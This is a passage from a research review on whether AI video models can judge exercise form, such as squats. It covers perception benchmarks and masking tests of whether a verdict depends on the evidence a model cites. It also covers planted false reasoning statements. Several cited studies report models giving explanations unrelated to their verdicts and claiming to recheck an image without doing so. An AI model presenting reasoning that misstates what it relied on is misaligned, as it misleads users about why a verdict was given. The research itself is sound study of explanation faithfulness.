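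GPT-5.5 also often got the timing of faults wrong. In longer videos, Zheng and colleagues asked for the start and end of each error and compared the model's interval with the annotated one. They measured overlap as the time the two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. GPT-5.5 reached an overlap of 70% in only 27% of cases. In one clip of high knees, only the early repetitions were too low, but the model marked almost the whole exercise. A learner who reviewed the marked section would mostly see good repetitions.

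More recent tests on still images suggest that perception remains the weak point. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 text and image questions that people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The most common mistake was misjudging a position, direction or path, which a model also has to judge when assessing a squat. Another language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one attributed nearly the same share to misperception.

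Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this rate by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on visual tasks.

Models fail much more often on harder images. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of their questions within three tries and 27.5% of those about counting. They kept only questions that people could answer and dropped those that were easy for models, so these figures overstate how often a model would fail on an ordinary picture.

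### Recognising good advice and writing it

Coaches give comments as well as verdicts, and *EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise the right comment. Each of its 3,521 questions pairs a clip with five comments. The clips show people playing a sport, cooking, dancing, making music, repairing a bike or practising a health procedure. One comment is based on what an expert said about the clip. GPT-4o wrote the other four, for instance by blaming a tight grip when the real problem was a low elbow. The team removed questions that language models could answer without the video, and experts checked the rest.

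In *ExAct*, models choose the right comment on a person's performance from five options, so random choice scores 20%. In the final version of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55%, compared with 62% for people without expertise and 82% for trained experts. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may score higher, but the task is also easier than coaching, because a coach has to come up with the comment.

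*FormCoach* (Zuo, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) had models write the advice themselves. Each model compared a learner's repetition with an expert's in 1,700 pairs across 22 exercises, and wrote a correction of at most 15 words for each pair. GPT-4.1 then graded every correction against one from a human expert. GPT-4.1 also scored highest of the models tested, with 58.2% for accuracy and 94.4% for how clear and actionable its advice was. These percentages look like average ratings on a five-point scale (about 2.9 and 4.7), so the accuracy score probably isn't the share of faults it found.

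The gap between the two ratings matters most for a learner, because advice can sound usable and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 named a fault that wasn't there in 74% of cases, according to its own grading, and the other ten models did so in 76% to 97%. Some of these may be real faults that the expert left out of a very short comment. The instructions also asked for corrections, which left models little room to reply that the squat was fine. When an app asks what to improve, invented faults may well replace the bias towards "correct".

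### Newer models and models trained for the task

Two papers from November 2026 include newer commercial models. In *StreamCoach*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to comment on basketball, soccer and bouldering videos and compared the comments with those of experts. A model's comment could count as a match only if it came within two seconds of the expert's.

| Model | Experts' criticisms matched | Experts' praise matched |
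|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 18% |
| StreamCoach, trained on this material | 65% | 61% |

All three commercial models matched criticism more often than praise, so they showed no general bias towards "correct" here. The timing rule makes the test strict, but a match may be weak evidence that the model and the expert made the same point. When Liang and colleagues gave a small untrained model the experts' timings, it matched 91% of the criticisms. But a model judge gave its comments only 1.2 out of 5 for agreeing with what the experts said, so it may often have criticised the wrong thing.

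*X-AQA* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. Ding, Ding and colleagues collected 40,163 training examples from 22 sources covering sports, fitness, rehabilitation and skills such as suturing, and trained a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give scores, verdicts and comments. They then tested it on new clips from the training sources and on four collections absent from the training data. The table gives rank correlation for scores and Cohen's kappa for verdicts. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement with the human labels, and 1 means perfect agreement.

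| Model | Familiar sources: scores | Familiar sources: verdicts | Unseen collections: scores | Unseen collections: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| X-AQA, the same model after training | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

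The newer commercial models beat chance on every measure, and by a clearer margin than in most of the April results. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Ding and colleagues didn't run the April models and, where they could, put written assessment criteria in the prompts. Agreement with the human labels is still low. The strongest models in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better, but neither November paper tested them.

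Training helped a great deal on familiar collections and much less on unseen ones. X-AQA lost its lead over the commercial models on the unseen collections, though the margins of error for verdicts, about 0.10 either way, are too wide to rank the models. Developers can't assume that the results on familiar collections will hold for learners who film themselves in new settings or do unfamiliar exercises.

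Ding and colleagues also report results for knees that cave inward, the fault in the squat example. On the Fitness-AQA squat videos, a system built specifically to detect this kind of error reached an F1 of 0.42, where 1 is perfect. X-AQA reached 0.24, the score a model would get if it found about a quarter of the faults and about a quarter of its flags were right. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0 because it didn't correctly flag a single fault.

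## Does the verdict depend on the evidence the explanation cites?

A video model that judges squats poorly is still sometimes right. When it is, masking the knees cited in its explanation can show whether the verdict depended on them. All the experiments below used general videos or still images, not clips of learners.

### The masking test, step by step

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to cite evidence for each step of their chain of thought. A step contains a small question such as "Where is the white dog?", an answer, a stretch of time and a box within the picture. For multiple-choice questions, the model judges one option at a time and answers yes or no. The test has four steps:

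1. The model receives 16 frames, writes its chain of thought and answers. Only correct answers count from here on.
2. The researchers black out every box the model cited, on the frames it cited. The model starts afresh, writes a new chain of thought and answers again.
3. They restore the frames, black out boxes of the same sizes on the same frames but at random positions, and run the model a third time.
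4. They count how many of the correct answers became wrong in each run.

The cite gap is then

cite gap = (flips with cited boxes masked − flips with random boxes masked) / answers correct at the start.

If 100 answers were correct, and 10 flip under the first mask and 4 under the second, the cite gap is 0.06.

The researchers used two sets of videos. CLEVRER has computer-generated scenes of simple objects colliding, with questions such as which event caused a collision. NExT-QA has everyday videos, with questions such as what a baby does as a dog walks away.

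| Videos | What the researchers blacked out | Correct answers that flipped | Flipped under the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | Boxes the model cited | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| CLEVRER | Boxes that the dataset marks as evidence | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| CLEVRER | The decisive object, on every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% |
| NExT-QA | Boxes the model cited | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA | The people or things the model named, on every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

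The cite gap, averaged over five models on each dataset, is 0.053 on CLEVRER and 0.003 on NExT-QA. One model, trained on both kinds of video, had a gap of 0.089 on CLEVRER and 0.003 on NExT-QA.

Checking whether the citations are grounded would not reveal this difference. On NExT-QA, the researchers used an object detector to look for the named thing in the cited frame. Where the detector found it, about 60% of the cited boxes matched its location, compared with under 20% of random boxes. The citations pass by this measure, but it may be too lenient, because one of the researchers checked 301 steps by hand and found the box on the right thing in only 52%. Misplaced boxes don't explain the small gap, which was still at most 0.011 when every box matched the detector's.

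The models did use the everyday videos for some answers, since blacking out every frame flipped 29% of the correct ones. Even among those flipped answers, which needed the video, masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5%, compared with 3.9% for the control.

### What the gap can and can't tell us

A small cite gap doesn't prove that the model ignored the region it cited, since it may have gotten the same information from another frame. This is quite plausible in NExT-QA, because the named people and things are visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a citation covers about two.

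Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore ran the entity-track test on two of the models. A detector searches all 16 frames for everything the chain of thought names, and the researchers black out what it finds. As a control, they black out boxes of the same sizes elsewhere. The gap is 0.047 (last row of the table), about as large as the cite gap on CLEVRER. So the answers depend on the dog, but hardly at all on the particular box around it.

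With the cited boxes blacked out, the models cited the same place in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually moved to another place on the same frame, which also suggests that they found the information again. But if that were the full explanation, the gap should be larger where a citation covers more of the frames that show the dog, and this happened in only one of five models. So the models may not use some of their citations. This wouldn't be surprising, since the training examples came from a larger model that already had the right answer, and 92 of the 100 examples that one researcher checked only located and described things.

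Even a large cite gap doesn't show that the written reasoning led to the answer. On CLEVRER, a model trained to answer without a chain of thought lost 10.7% of its correct answers when the researchers masked the marked evidence and 4.0% under the control. Its answers depended on the evidence even though it cited none.

The test is also limited because masking shows only whether the cited region is necessary for the answer, while "the evidence behind the verdict" suggests that it is sufficient too. Testing sufficiency would mean blacking out everything except the cited region and checking whether the model still gives the same answer, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy didn't do. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) did assess sufficiency, for models that reason with pieces of still images, and found that the visual parts of the reasoning were often insufficient for the answer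 and sometimes irrelevant to it.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy manually checked whether the steps in 100 chains of thought from two models would, if true, support the verdict. In 63 cases they would, and in 34 they had no bearing on it. The share with supporting steps was about the same for right verdicts (50 of 79) as for wrong ones (13 of 21), so an explanation that supported its verdict was no sign that the verdict was right.

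### Deleting the cited moment

Coaches refer to a moment more often than to a box, as in "at 2.1 seconds your knees cave inward". In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) tested such citations in ten released video models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Their developers had trained these models to name the relevant stretch of video as well as answer the question.

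Most existing test questions can't show whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. In four popular collections, Shu and colleagues deleted the part of each video that human annotators had marked as the evidence, and one model still correctly answered about 90% of the questions it had previously got right. The answer was available elsewhere in the video or could be inferred from the wording of the question. So they built another collection, ReliaNeedle, by inserting a short clip of a real action into an unrelated video and asking about that clip. When the clip is deleted, the same model correctly answers less than 30% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

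Their measure, ReGAP, uses the model's confidence in its answer, so it also detects effects too small to flip the answer. If *p* is the probability the model gives its original answer, and logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), then for each question

*c* = logit(average *p* with random stretches deleted) − logit(*p* with the cited stretch deleted).

ReGAP is the average of *c* divided by the model's average confidence on the full video, |logit(*p*)|. A ReGAP of 0 means the cited stretch matters no more than any other of the same length. A ReGAP of 1 means deleting the cited stretch typically brings the probability down to about one half. The table shows four of the ten models and the general model their developers started from.

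| Model | Accuracy | Citations that hit the evidence | ReGAP | ReGAP when the citation misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting point) | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8% | 42.9% | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1% | 17.5% | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Eight of the ten trained models were more accurate than their starting point, but nine of the ten depended less on the stretch they cited. Training a model to cite evidence had, in most cases, weakened the link between citation and answer. (Whether better training can strengthen it is a separate question.)

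The last column is the most worrying for a learner. A faithful explanation of a mistake would cite whatever led the model to the wrong answer, so deleting that evidence should affect the answer. For the models that answer in a single pass, including the bottom three in the table, deleting a wrongly cited stretch made almost no difference, which means the answer barely depended on it.

ReliaNeedle largely rules out the possibility that the model found the evidence again elsewhere, because the evidence occurs only in the inserted clip. But part of that clip can remain after the deletion, because Shu and colleagues count a citation as a hit if the overlap is at least 30%.

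### The squat clip under the mask

In the 3.5-second squat clip, only one of 16 frames can show the knees caving inward. Suppose a model answers "Fault: your knees cave inward" and cites the knees in frame 9. A researcher blacks out the knees in that frame and, in a separate run, blacks out a box of the same size elsewhere in the frame.

If only the first mask changes the verdict to "correct form", the verdict depended on those knees. If neither mask changes it, the model can't have found the fault again in another frame, as it might in NExT-QA. It might still have inferred the fault from the hips or feet in frame 9, but the verdict more likely came from something else, such as the caption "first week of training".

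The cite gap can depend on where the second box falls. On CLEVRER, random boxes often covered empty floor. One model had a positive cite gap that vanished when Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy looked only at cases where the random box covered another object. Its answers had depended on the objects in the scene, but no more on the cited object than on the others. For the squat, the control should therefore cover something like an elbow rather than the gym wall.

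A rounded back visible in all 16 frames is more like the dog in NExT-QA. Masking the back in one frame would probably not change the verdict, whether or not the model had used it, so the researcher would have to mask it in every frame.

Praise should be tested in the same way. "Your knees stay over your toes throughout" is a claim about the whole clip, so the researcher has to black out the knees in every frame. If the model still writes the sentence, it can't have come from looking at the knees. I expect this would happen fairly often, because some models readily assume correct form, but nobody in these studies tested it.

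One clip wouldn't show whether the verdict depends on the cited evidence, since even random boxes flipped 4.5% of correct answers on CLEVRER. The test also needs verdicts that were initially correct, so a model that catches a quarter of knee faults would need 400 faulty squats to produce 100 correct flags.

### Answering without the evidence

The blind test is a cruder version of masking, in which researchers black out every frame or remove the video and record the model's answer. On NExT-QA, 71% of correct answers stayed correct under this test. That is less alarming than it may look, because the models were answering yes or no to one option at a time, and "no" is right for four options out of five.

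Larger and newer models do use the video. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, questions about silent clips of household and other daily activities. The models were right 83% to 98% of the time when the clip showed the answer, compared with 24% to 42% without the video.

Problems arise when the clip shows the scene but not the answer, as when a squat is filmed from the side and the knees can't be seen moving towards each other. Zhang and colleagues included questions where visible clues only narrow the answer down, so a good reply would be "probably". By default, every model gave a definite answer to at least 93% of these questions. Most of those answers agreed with the clues, but the user had no way of knowing they were inferences.

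When a question couldn't be answered from the clip at all, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 48% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39%. These rates should have risen when the researchers removed the video entirely, but they fell to 5% and 16%. Blank clips were easier for the models to detect. In the same part of the study, GPT-6.1 Terra declined on 73% of blank clips but on only 40% of ordinary clips that lacked the answer. So an AI coach that declines to assess a black screen may still assess a learner's knees when the clip doesn't show them.

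Models did considerably better when Zhang and colleagues told them that they could answer, guess or decline. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 78% of the unanswerable questions and almost none of the answerable ones. It gave a suitable guess on half of those with partial clues, up from 3%. The other models improved less on guessing and often declined when they could have made a useful guess.

### Signals that never arrive and signals that lose

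If masking the knees doesn't change a verdict, the model may not have registered them, or it may have registered them but relied on its expectations instead. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They ran the five stress tests in their benchmark, REVEAL, on 11 video models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most of the tests.

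| Stress test | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement, such as a pan or zoom | 98% | 10–20% (range for all models) | Signal never properly encoded |
| Combine four frames that each show a different quarter of the picture | over 92% of correct answers survive | 11% survive | Signal never properly combined |
| Notice shuffled frames or cuts in time | 97% | 31% | Expectations override the signal |
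| Reject a false claim by a self-described video expert | 90% | 79% | Expectations override the signal |
| Report the order of cooking steps after an editor has rearranged them | 95% | 69% | Expectations override the signal |

The diagnoses come from the Qwen family of open-weight models, whose internal numbers researchers can inspect. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property of the video from those numbers at successive stages. Guessing whether a video is running forwards or backwards is right 50% of the time. A probe was right 73% of the time just after the vision encoder but only 51% to 53% of the time in the late layers of the language model, so the information was present at first and later disappeared. For camera movement, where guessing is right 25% of the time, the probe reached only 39% at the encoder and never did better afterwards.

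This is consistent with expectations overriding visual information in the later layers, but doesn't prove that they do. A simple classifier can fail to detect information that is still present in a different form, and commercial models may work differently.

In a more direct test of the influence of wording, Sethuraman and colleagues asked one Qwen model about a cooking video with a question that already contained the recipe, ending in "fold, and serve. What is the last action in the video?" They then replaced the video with random noise and measured how far the model's predicted next words shifted. The predictions hardly changed when the question seemed to contain the answer, with a shift of 0.10 compared with 1.98 for a neutral question (0 would mean identical predictions).

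A learner who writes "I kept my knees out the whole way up, how was my form?" is asking this type of question. A model that cannot distinguish forward from reversed video would also have trouble telling a fault on the way up from one on the way down.

The distinction also affects how a developer should fix the problem. If the encoder never captures the movement, changing the instructions won't help, and the developer needs better frames or a better encoder. If the encoder captures the movement but an expectation overrides it, a more neutral question may be enough.

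### Seeing the evidence and not acting on it

Four papers from autumn 2026 examine how a model can have the right evidence but not use it, or use it to reach the wrong answer. All four used still images, so their results may not carry over to video.

In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed five models 457 ambiguous images, such as a photo of several cars in different colours with the question "What color is the car?" The right response is to list the options or ask which car the user means, but the models picked a single answer 96% to 100% of the time. When Dai and colleagues told the models to list the possible answers first, four of the five still gave a single answer in 49% to 85% of cases, often right after listing several. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 10%.

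Marking the objects in the image barely helped those four models. Adding an explicit procedure to the marks (inspect, judge whether the evidence singles out one object, then decide) cut the rate to between 8% and 12% for all five. But procedures don't always help. In later experiments on recognising the stage of an activity, a generic procedure lowered Gemini's accuracy on traffic scenes by 32 percentage points.

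For exercise videos, verdicts that don't depend on the cited evidence may be less of a problem than poor perception. In the *FitAQA* tests, GPT-5.5 judged form almost perfectly once it had a correct description of the movement. But the description was text, and models may give more weight to text than to video.

Two of the papers suggest that text has an advantage. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models first answered a set of questions about the visual evidence. Even when they got all of these right, they were less accurate on the final question if the wording strongly suggested a particular answer. Rewording the text could change the final decision while the visual evidence stayed the same. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports experiments on the internal components of eleven open models, using images that contradict what a model expects. A small set of components in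 the second half of the network carries the image evidence to the answer. Disabling them made the models answer from their expectations, but amplifying them recovered only 12% to 33% of the cases where a model had followed its expectations instead of the image. Blurring the image also made models rely on it less.

The fourth paper, *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026), tests whether evidence increases support for the right answer. In one example, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. When the question is about the boy, a close look at his umbrella should make "blue" more likely. If the question changes to the woman, a close look at her umbrella should make "red" more likely. The paper's transfer score measures how much of the original boost goes to the newly correct answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

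One model received the same visual observations through different add-on modules. The most accurate module answered 84.6% of 960 questions correctly but had a transfer score of 0.07, and most of its boost stayed with the old answer. Another module answered 83.3% correctly and had a transfer score of 0.65. Comparing accuracy alone would have put the first module slightly ahead and hidden the large difference in how the two used evidence.

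Something similar could happen in a gym clip with two people. Suppose the training partner's knees cave inward, and the model counts this against the learner and cites the partner's knees. Masking those knees would change the verdict, so the citation would pass the masking test even though the fault is the partner's.

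## Why does written reasoning drift away from the video?

A video model can begin its reasoning with something the video shows and, a few sentences later, describe something that never happened. Luo and colleagues call this "visual thinking drift", and also use the term for reasoning that relies on only part of the clip.

There are two competing explanations. The model may attend less to the video as its own text grows, or it may keep attending to the video but not use it to check what it has already written. Researchers have tested both explanations on general videos and still images, but not on clips of learners.

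### Reasoning first can lower accuracy

Luo and colleagues gave models ten sets of video questions and compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on eight of the ten sets when it reasoned first, and the smaller 3B version did worse on nine. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, did better on seven with reasoning. The table shows accuracy on six of the sets.

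| Question set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer (invented details) | 51.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Video-MME (general) | 59.2% | 54.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| MVBench (20 kinds of task) | 63.6% | 59.8% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| VSI-Bench (space and distance) | 32.3% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 45.3% |
| VideoMMMU (specialist knowledge) | 47.3% | 47.8% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
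| EventHallusion (invented events) | 64.5% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

Within MVBench, reasoning before answering hurt most on questions that people can answer at a glance, such as whether the scene changes, and helped with counting movements or actions. A squat coach has to judge whether the knees cave inward, which is more like the first type of question, and count how many repetitions were deep enough, which is more like the second. This may be one reason why asking models to describe an exercise video before judging it had mixed results.

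Later tests found smaller losses. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) retested three models that other teams had trained to reason about video, using up to 256 frames instead of the 32 that Luo and colleagues had used. Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy on Video-MME by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points and raised it on VideoMMMU by 1.0 to 3.4. The questions that models got right only after reasoning were typically about maths or physics lessons, with clear images and several steps to work through.

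Some newer models gain from reasoning. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) reports that turning it on raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 3.8 points on videos without subtitles and by 5.8 points with them, but lowered KimiVL-16B's score by 3.3 points in both cases. In *DataVista* (2026), which tests models on videos that present data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6% and the ordinary version 46.2%. The 32B model also gained overall, but lost 2.5 points on questions about the video's narrative. So reasoning before answering doesn't lower scores in general, but it can for a particular model and type of question.

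A higher average also doesn't mean that any one explanation is sound. When Luo and colleagues had a model answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose in most cases, which suggests that single chains of thought are unstable. A learner normally sees only one chain, and a second run on the same squat video might give different reasons or even a different verdict.

### The hairdryer that nobody plugged in

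In one example, a person picks up a red hairdryer and puts it on the floor. The question is why the hairdryer wouldn't work if the person tried to turn it on, and the options are that it was already unplugged at the start or that the person unplugged it during the video. According to a larger model's notes on the clip, nothing suggests that it was ever plugged in.

The model's reasoning begins with the claim that the person "is seen plugging in the red electric device". It then adds an attempt to turn the hairdryer on, observes that the video doesn't show it working, and concludes that the person might have unplugged it during the video. If somebody had plugged it in, this would be a reasonable guess. (The response earned no reward in a training method that Luo and colleagues designed to favour grounded reasoning.)

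To explain such cases, they start from how a model chooses its next token. In simplified form,

p(next token) ∝ exp(*L* + *V*),

where *L* is how strongly the text so far favours that token and *V* is how strongly the video favours it. Suppose the text favours "plugs in" over "puts down" by 3 units, because people usually plug hairdryers in, and the video favours "puts down" by 2. The model is then e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, times as likely to write "plugs in". Once it has done so, those words become part of the text that determines *L* for every later token, and "unplugged" becomes a natural thing to write. The model can't go back and delete the sentence. It can only contradict it later.

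Luo and colleagues argue that *L* usually far outweighs *V*, and that the video's influence shrinks further as the text grows because the model attends increasingly to its own words. This is their interpretation, and they don't report measurements of it.

They also point out that small risks add up. If each step is wrong with probability ε, the probability that a chain of *T* steps contains no error is

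(1 − ε)^*T*.

If a chain has 20 steps, each independently 98% reliable, the chance that every step is correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one chain in three contains at least one error. With five steps, the chance that every step is correct would be about 90%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The first assumption is doubtful, because a model that invents a plug is more likely to invent someone unplugging it. If errors cluster and the average reliability stays at 98%, more than 67% of chains will be free of errors, but the flawed chains will contain more errors each. The second assumption matters more for the verdict. If models recovered from the errors in half of the flawed chains, about 83% of all chains would still end correctly, so we need to know how often models recover.

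### Planting a false statement

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, measured this with still images and ten open-weight models that reason before they answer. They wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. When the question was about the colour of a tennis player's shorts, which were black in the photo, they wrote "The tennis player's shorts are blue." The photo stayed in the input, so the model could have checked the sentence at any point.

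As a control, they planted a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one. For comparison, they also replaced the image with text containing the same information, such as a description of the scene that mentions black shorts.

| Material | Right after a neutral sentence | Right after a false statement | Gave the false answer | Right after a false statement, with text instead of the image |
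|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 50% | 46% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 20% | 79% |
| Maths problems shown as images | 94% | 78% | 14% | 87% |

A single false sentence made the models get wrong almost half of the photograph questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Even on questions where the model had originally given the right answer with a probability above 99%, recovery was only about 48%, so uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the errors. Recovery ranged from 84% for Gemma-4-26B to 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Nine of the ten models, all except Qwen3.6-35B, recovered more often on text than on photographs.

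These results suggest that a drifting explanation can be faithful even though it isn't grounded in the video. When a planted sentence changes the answer, the written reasoning has influenced that answer, which most masking tests can't establish.

As with all edited reasoning, the model might never have written the sentence itself, so it could be better or worse at recovering from its own mistakes. I would guess worse, because a model is most likely to make mistakes where the picture is hard to read, and Lyu and colleagues used only questions the model could answer.

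### What makes recovery more likely

Lyu and colleagues think recovery is easier on charts and maths problems because a false number clashes with other printed evidence or leads to an odd result. In a photograph, a wrong colour is as believable as the right one. Exercise feedback is probably more like the photographs, since knees that cave inward and knees that don't are both ordinary. Recovery averaged 47% on the 157 photo questions about an object's state or pose.

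The wording of the false statement also affects recovery. On a subset of 250 photo questions, average recovery fell from 47% to 34% when the false statement began with "Looking at the image". Models often write such phrases, and a learner may well take "looking at the video, your knees stay in line" as a sign that the model has checked. When the researchers instead presented the false statement as a condition given in the problem, recovery fell from 48% to 8% for InternVL3.5-8B but rose from 17% to 55% for Kimi-VL-A3B.

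Moving the false statement from the model's reasoning to the user's message also had opposite effects on different models. Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B, the best at recovering from false statements in its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%. A model that recovers well from false statements in its own reasoning may therefore accept a learner's false claim, such as "I kept my knees out".

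Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally recovered more often on photographs, but even the 35B model did so only 50% of the time. The rate was 14% for the 2B model and 37% for both the 4B and 9B models. When the evidence was text, the 4B model recovered 89% of the time.

### The same kind of test on video

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted errors in reasoning about 100 real-world video clips, which averaged eight seconds. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o generated false details that fit the context, and the researchers picked the one that the tested model gave the highest probability. This makes the errors more like ones the model might have made on its own.

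The models explicitly corrected the planted error in at most 7% of cases. When the error was a wrong object in the first step, 76% to 92% of the continuations built on it, according to a model judge. Most of the others reached a conclusion that fitted the video without mentioning the error.

Errors in later steps lowered accuracy less, so the opening sentences are the most important to check. InternVL3-8B answered 42% of questions correctly when the first step contained a wrong object and 66% when the third step did. Zhu and colleagues think the correct sentences already written help the model reason correctly despite the error. A later error may also have less effect because less reasoning remains after it.

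### Fading attention or missing doubt?

Attention determines how much each earlier token, including those that represent the picture, contributes to a language model's choice of the next token. Researchers can measure attention in open-weight models, so they can test whether drift comes from a loss of attention to the picture.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured attention in eight models as they reasoned about still images. Attention to the picture peaked within the first few tens of written tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) found that invented content was markedly more common among the 30% of tokens written with the least attention to the picture. But this is a correlation, and a model might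 attend less to the picture because it is already writing about something that isn't there.

Sammani and Deligiannis then tested whether fading is harmful by deleting every picture token partway through the reasoning. If models still needed the pictures, accuracy should drop sharply. On MVBench, Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.0% to 60.5% when the tokens were deleted after 25 written tokens, but only to 65.0% when they were deleted after 100. On another set of video questions, the same model lost 3 points with deletion after 25 tokens and 0.3 points with deletion after 100. Some still-image logic problems required the picture for longer.

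The models seem to take most of what they need from the video early, then work from what they have written and whatever information about the video remains in their internal representations of those words. This isn't harmful in itself, since a person can also look carefully, take notes and reason from them. It becomes harmful when what the model wrote is wrong and nothing sends it back to the video.

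The planted-statement experiment supports this reading. Lyu and colleagues put the false sentence at the very start, before attention had time to fade, and the models still adopted it. They also measured attention to the image over the next 100 tokens in four models, for each of the three kinds of material. In nine of the twelve combinations, attention did not clearly differ between chains that recovered and chains that didn't. In the other three, it was 30% to 36% higher in the chains that recovered.

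Even when the models were misled, they attended to the right part of the picture. Relative to its size, the object in question got about 3.9 times as much attention as the rest of the photo when MiMo-VL-7B adopted the false statement, and 3.8 times as much when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1, so attention may partly explain why that model was misled.

The misled chains rarely contained any doubt. Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 chains. Among those that ended in the false answer, only 2% by one model's count and 7% by the other's included any mention of a conflict with the image. More than half of the successful recoveries also used the true fact without any mention of the conflict. In 742 chains, the reasoning settled on the false answer but the final answer was right. A learner who received such a reply would read reasons for one verdict and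 then see the opposite one.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is harder to explain with either account. The researchers let models reason about a still image, mostly a diagram or maths problem, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and simultaneously swapped the image for a similar one with a different answer. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. Versions trained for long reasoning did worse than ordinary ones. A model's statement that it will check the image again is therefore poor evidence that it has done so.

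When the user asked the model in a new message to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%, and attention to the image rose much more than it had after the model's own promise to do so. This partly supports the attention account. But a user's request may also make the model more willing to question its earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether fading attention was the main cause by amplifying attention to the image without adding a request to check. The two methods they used changed recovery by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points. If fading attention were the main cause, the gain should have been much larger. They tested only two models, neither of which was in the swap experiment.

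I think a lack of doubt explains the planted errors better than fading attention does. Fading attention could still contribute to details that a model invents late in a long chain, which the planted-statement test doesn't cover. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) question even that in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, because they found that invented text comes mainly from steps where the model reasons by association. Attention may also matter more for video than for photographs, because a video has many frames and a brief fault in a squat may appear in only one of them.

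### Getting the model to check

Prompting a model to doubt a false statement helped on photographs but sometimes backfired on charts and maths problems. Lyu and colleagues added "Let me check this condition against the image." after the false statement. This raised recovery on photographs for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts, recovery fell by 14.5 points for Qwen3.6-35B, and when the planted statement was true, the same cue cut that model's accuracy from 100% to 80%. In one case the model confirmed that the statement matched the chart and answered "True" instead of giving the number the question asked for.

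Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false statement, checks it against the image and corrects it. They also trained a control version of each model on the same questions with true statements.

| Model | Recovery before training | After control training | After training on corrections |
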